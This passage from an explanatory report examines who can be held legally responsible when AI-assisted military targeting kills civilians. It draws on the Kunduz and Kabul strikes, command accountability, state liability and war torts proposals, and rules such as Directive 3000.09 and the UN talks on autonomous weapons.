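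| Longest prison sentence for negligence | 30 years, or life in extreme cases | 3 years | 3 months, or 18 months if someone dies |

The American maximum penalties come from Joseph L. Jordan's *UCMJ Article 92*, a law firm's guide. They are very low for a strike that kills a family. Few of a vendor's engineers can be charged with the offence, because military law rarely applies to civilians.

Dereliction also requires an identifiable duty. Lawson's orders were specific, with two guides at each checkpoint and a list of names. If the general's orders require only that she "use AI responsibly", she can argue that she did. If they require her to read a sample of approved files every week and she has not opened one since March, the prosecutor's case is much easier.

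### Who was punished after Kunduz and Kabul?

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders), killing 42 people. According to CENTCOM (2016), US Central Command's summary of the investigation, the crew was looking for an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away. Investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and blamed human error, fatigue, the pace of operations and equipment failures. They concluded that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital.

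The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. One officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan, seven people received letters of reprimand, six were sent to counselling and two had to retrain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016). Nobody faced a court-martial. Central Command accepted that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but said the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

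Courthouse News reported that John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the supposed requirement of intent "flatly wrong". His view has support, since the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but a prosecutor would still have to show that someone at Kunduz was aware of the risk.

The decision not to charge anyone with dereliction is harder to explain. The military had determined that the errors did not amount to criminal negligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Military punishes 16 troops in Afghan hospital attack*. But dereliction requires only simple negligence, and the command had itself found breaches of the rules. Commanders probably could have convened a court-martial, but they chose reprimands, some of which ended careers.

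In Kabul on 29 August 2021, a drone strike killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine others, including seven children. Intelligence had suggested that someone in a white Toyota Corolla would attack the airport, and a team followed Ahmadi's car through the city. General Chris Donahue, the ground commander at the airport, approved the strike, according to Janes.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, reviewed the case. He found "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" but no violation of law, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes. Said left discipline to commanders, calling it "commander business", according to Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*.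 He also recommended a "red team" to challenge the conclusions behind a strike.

The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked the heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command for recommendations, and they proposed no action against anyone. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said there was "not a strong enough case" for personal accountability, according to CBS News' *No troops will be charged in Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*. He blamed "a breakdown in process", not negligence or poor leadership, as Good Morning America reported. That explanation is incomplete, because people designed the process and were in charge of it. General Frank McKenzie, one of the two men advising Austin, led Central Command at the time of the strike, so he was in effect advising on his own organisation.

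*'Mistakes' in War* (Hathaway and Khan 2024) treats the two strikes as part of a longer pattern of attacks that the military called mistakes or accidents. Investigators found breaches of the rules at Kunduz, which led to discipline, but they found none at Kabul and nobody was disciplined. This difference matters for AI because an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds breaks no rule if the army's procedures allow it, and a review like Said's would then probably clear both him and the general.

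### Accountability short of a conviction

The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* explains that, besides preventing war crimes, commanders must prevent, investigate and punish lesser breaches of the law of war, if necessary by discipline. The American law professor James Kraska builds on this military tradition with his idea of "command accountability", under which commanders answer for the AI weapons they use even when the harm was unintended and nobody committed a crime. They may be reprimanded or lose their command instead of going to prison.

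The US Navy already works this way at sea. In 2017 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker and ten sailors died. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) attributes the accident to a confusing navigation interface. The Navy still removed the captain, and he later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, as did a chief petty officer who had not properly trained the crew on the steering console. Although neither man had designed the console, both were responsible for the people who used it, much as the general is responsible for the analysts and the major.

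Kraska's approach suits the general well. Her superiors could remove her because her unit kills too many civilians, without proving what she knew or explaining the model. But this works only if they want to act. In both *Lawson* and the *McCain* case, the dead were American service members. No court-martial followed the deaths at Kunduz and Kabul, where the victims were foreign civilians. Four cases cannot prove that nationality made the difference, but they are a reason not to leave the decision entirely to the side that carried out the attack.

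### What the state owes

A state can be responsible for a strike even if no one identifies a guilty officer. Bo and colleagues explain that someone whose conduct counts as the state's own must have breached one of the state's international obligations. The general rules on state responsibility do not require fault, although a particular obligation may.

Armed forces are an organ of the state, so their conduct is easily attributed to it. Malik and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't matter who or what carried out the action. If the analyst, the major and the general each contributed a small error, a court does not have to decide whose error was worst.

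The harder question is whether the state breached an obligation. A strike that kills civilians by mistake can be lawful, because the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target but does not require them to be right. The careful officer probably complied by comparing images and asking for a recent confirmation, but the hurried officer probably did not, because he had time to open the file and approved the strike in 20 seconds. Bo and colleagues note that failing to take precautions is not in itself an international crime, so the hurried officer's state could be responsible for the strike even if he is not convicted.

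Enforcement is weak because one state usually has to bring the claim against another, and international courts need both states' consent. Iran sued the United States over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 people. In 1996 the two governments settled, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The payment did not depend on whether the crew's mistake was trusting a mislabelled icon, as Crootof says, or ignoring correct computer data, as other accounts say.

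Individuals have much less chance of making a foreign state pay. Relatives of people killed in the 2009 tanker strike sued Germany, but its Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that German state liability law does not cover military operations abroad. Hathaway and Squires (2026) write in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that international law requires compensation only for unlawful harm, and that even then civilians often receive nothing. After the Kunduz hospital strike, American commanders made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families, but such payments are voluntary.

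### War torts and strict liability

Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war that their autonomous weapons cause. She argued that such a weapon could destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so no one would be guilty of a war crime. Her proposal is an international version of tort law, which lets victims of civil wrongs claim compensation. She compared the situation to the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured many strangers by accident and courts responded by developing modern tort law.

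*War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) extended the proposal to any weapon and to lawful as well as unlawful harm. In a decision-support case, the shopkeeper's relatives would then have to prove only that the strike killed him and that he was a civilian, not that the major skipped a feasible check. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) favours a permanent system over a separate commission for each conflict, such as the one proposed for Ukraine, because separate commissions help only the victims of wars that attract enough political support.

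If states are strictly liable, victims do not have to explain an opaque system, and the state has a financial reason to reduce errors for which no one could be prosecuted. The strength of that incentive depends on the size of the payments. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 AI-assisted strikes a month, 50 hit the wrong target, and each of those kills two civilians. A second review would halve the errors and cost $300,000 a month. If the state pays $5,000 for each death, the review saves $250,000 a month, less than it costs. At $100,000 for each death, it saves $5 million. Small payments could even make things worse by letting officials treat civilian deaths as a routine expense.

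Getting states to agree to pay would be a larger obstacle. Crootof conceded in 2016 that states had shown little interest in international tort liability. A government may fear fraudulent claims from areas it cannot inspect, or object to compensating civilians whom its enemy deliberately placed near a target.

Scharf and Bazzy object that strict liability drops the requirement of fault. This is persuasive if the penalty is prison. A general who tested the model, limited its use and investigated every complaint should not go to jail because the 5,000th recommendation was wrong. The objection is much less persuasive if the state pays compensation. Compensation does not make anyone a criminal, and taxpayers can bear the cost of a war more easily than a family that has lost its home. States can therefore be strictly liable while commanders are liable only if they were at fault.

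### Deciding in advance who is responsible

Compensation does not settle what the general should do in practice, but an army can, by assigning each decision to a named person before the system goes into use. Miller, a US Army lawyer, suggests in the 2021 article *Command Responsibility* that such rules for autonomous weapons should enable commanders to understand a system's limits, restrict where and how long it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

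The strike order already names the major who approved it. It should also name who chose the score above which people are referred to analysts, who set the quota, and who last confirmed that the database was fit for use. Otherwise the major's will be the only name on record, and investigators will be tempted to blame the major.

**Weapons reviews.** Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. An army that routinely kills on the recommendations of a model that ranks people has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, even if the model is not obviously a weapon. The public can seldom check whether these reviews happen. Malik and colleagues report that no state has publicly disclosed one for an AI-driven cyber tool. For autonomous cyber weapons, they propose notifying a legislative committee within 72 hours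 of authorisation, but find that at most one of the six oversight bodies they studied could lawfully receive such a notice today.

Someone in the army should have to test each substantial change to the system against old cases and sign for the result, because a review of the March version is little evidence of how well a June update will work if it doubles the number of names the system recommends. If the update then fails on records from one district, investigators can ask the person who signed whether the test included records from that district.

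*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should suspend an AI system in comparable missions, followed by an independent review and a public explanation. The commentary reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so a complete shutdown would have been very disruptive. An enemy could also fabricate evidence to trigger one. Limiting the pause to comparable missions reduces both problems. After Minab, for example, the Pentagon could have suspended strikes on fixed sites with old records while still using Maven against missile launchers.

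Rules like these last only as long as an institution wants them. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people for the work, according to Crootof, but under Hegseth it eliminated the positions.

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, assigns some responsibility in advance. Its 2023 version requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, and a major change to an approved weapon's algorithms or targets can require fresh approval. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also covers weapons that suggest targets to their operators, though these generally do not need the senior approval. Because it is about weapon systems, it does not clearly cover planning software such as Maven,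 which does not itself fire weapons. In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill proposed extending the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development or recommend attacks, but it did not include an automatic pause.

The UN talks have a similar limit. Their May 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. It calls for human judgement and control, with limits on target types and on an operation's duration and area. Jurist and CNA reported that the review conference in November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Even a binding treaty with that definition would not cover the model that ranked the shopkeeper, because the major had to approve the strike.
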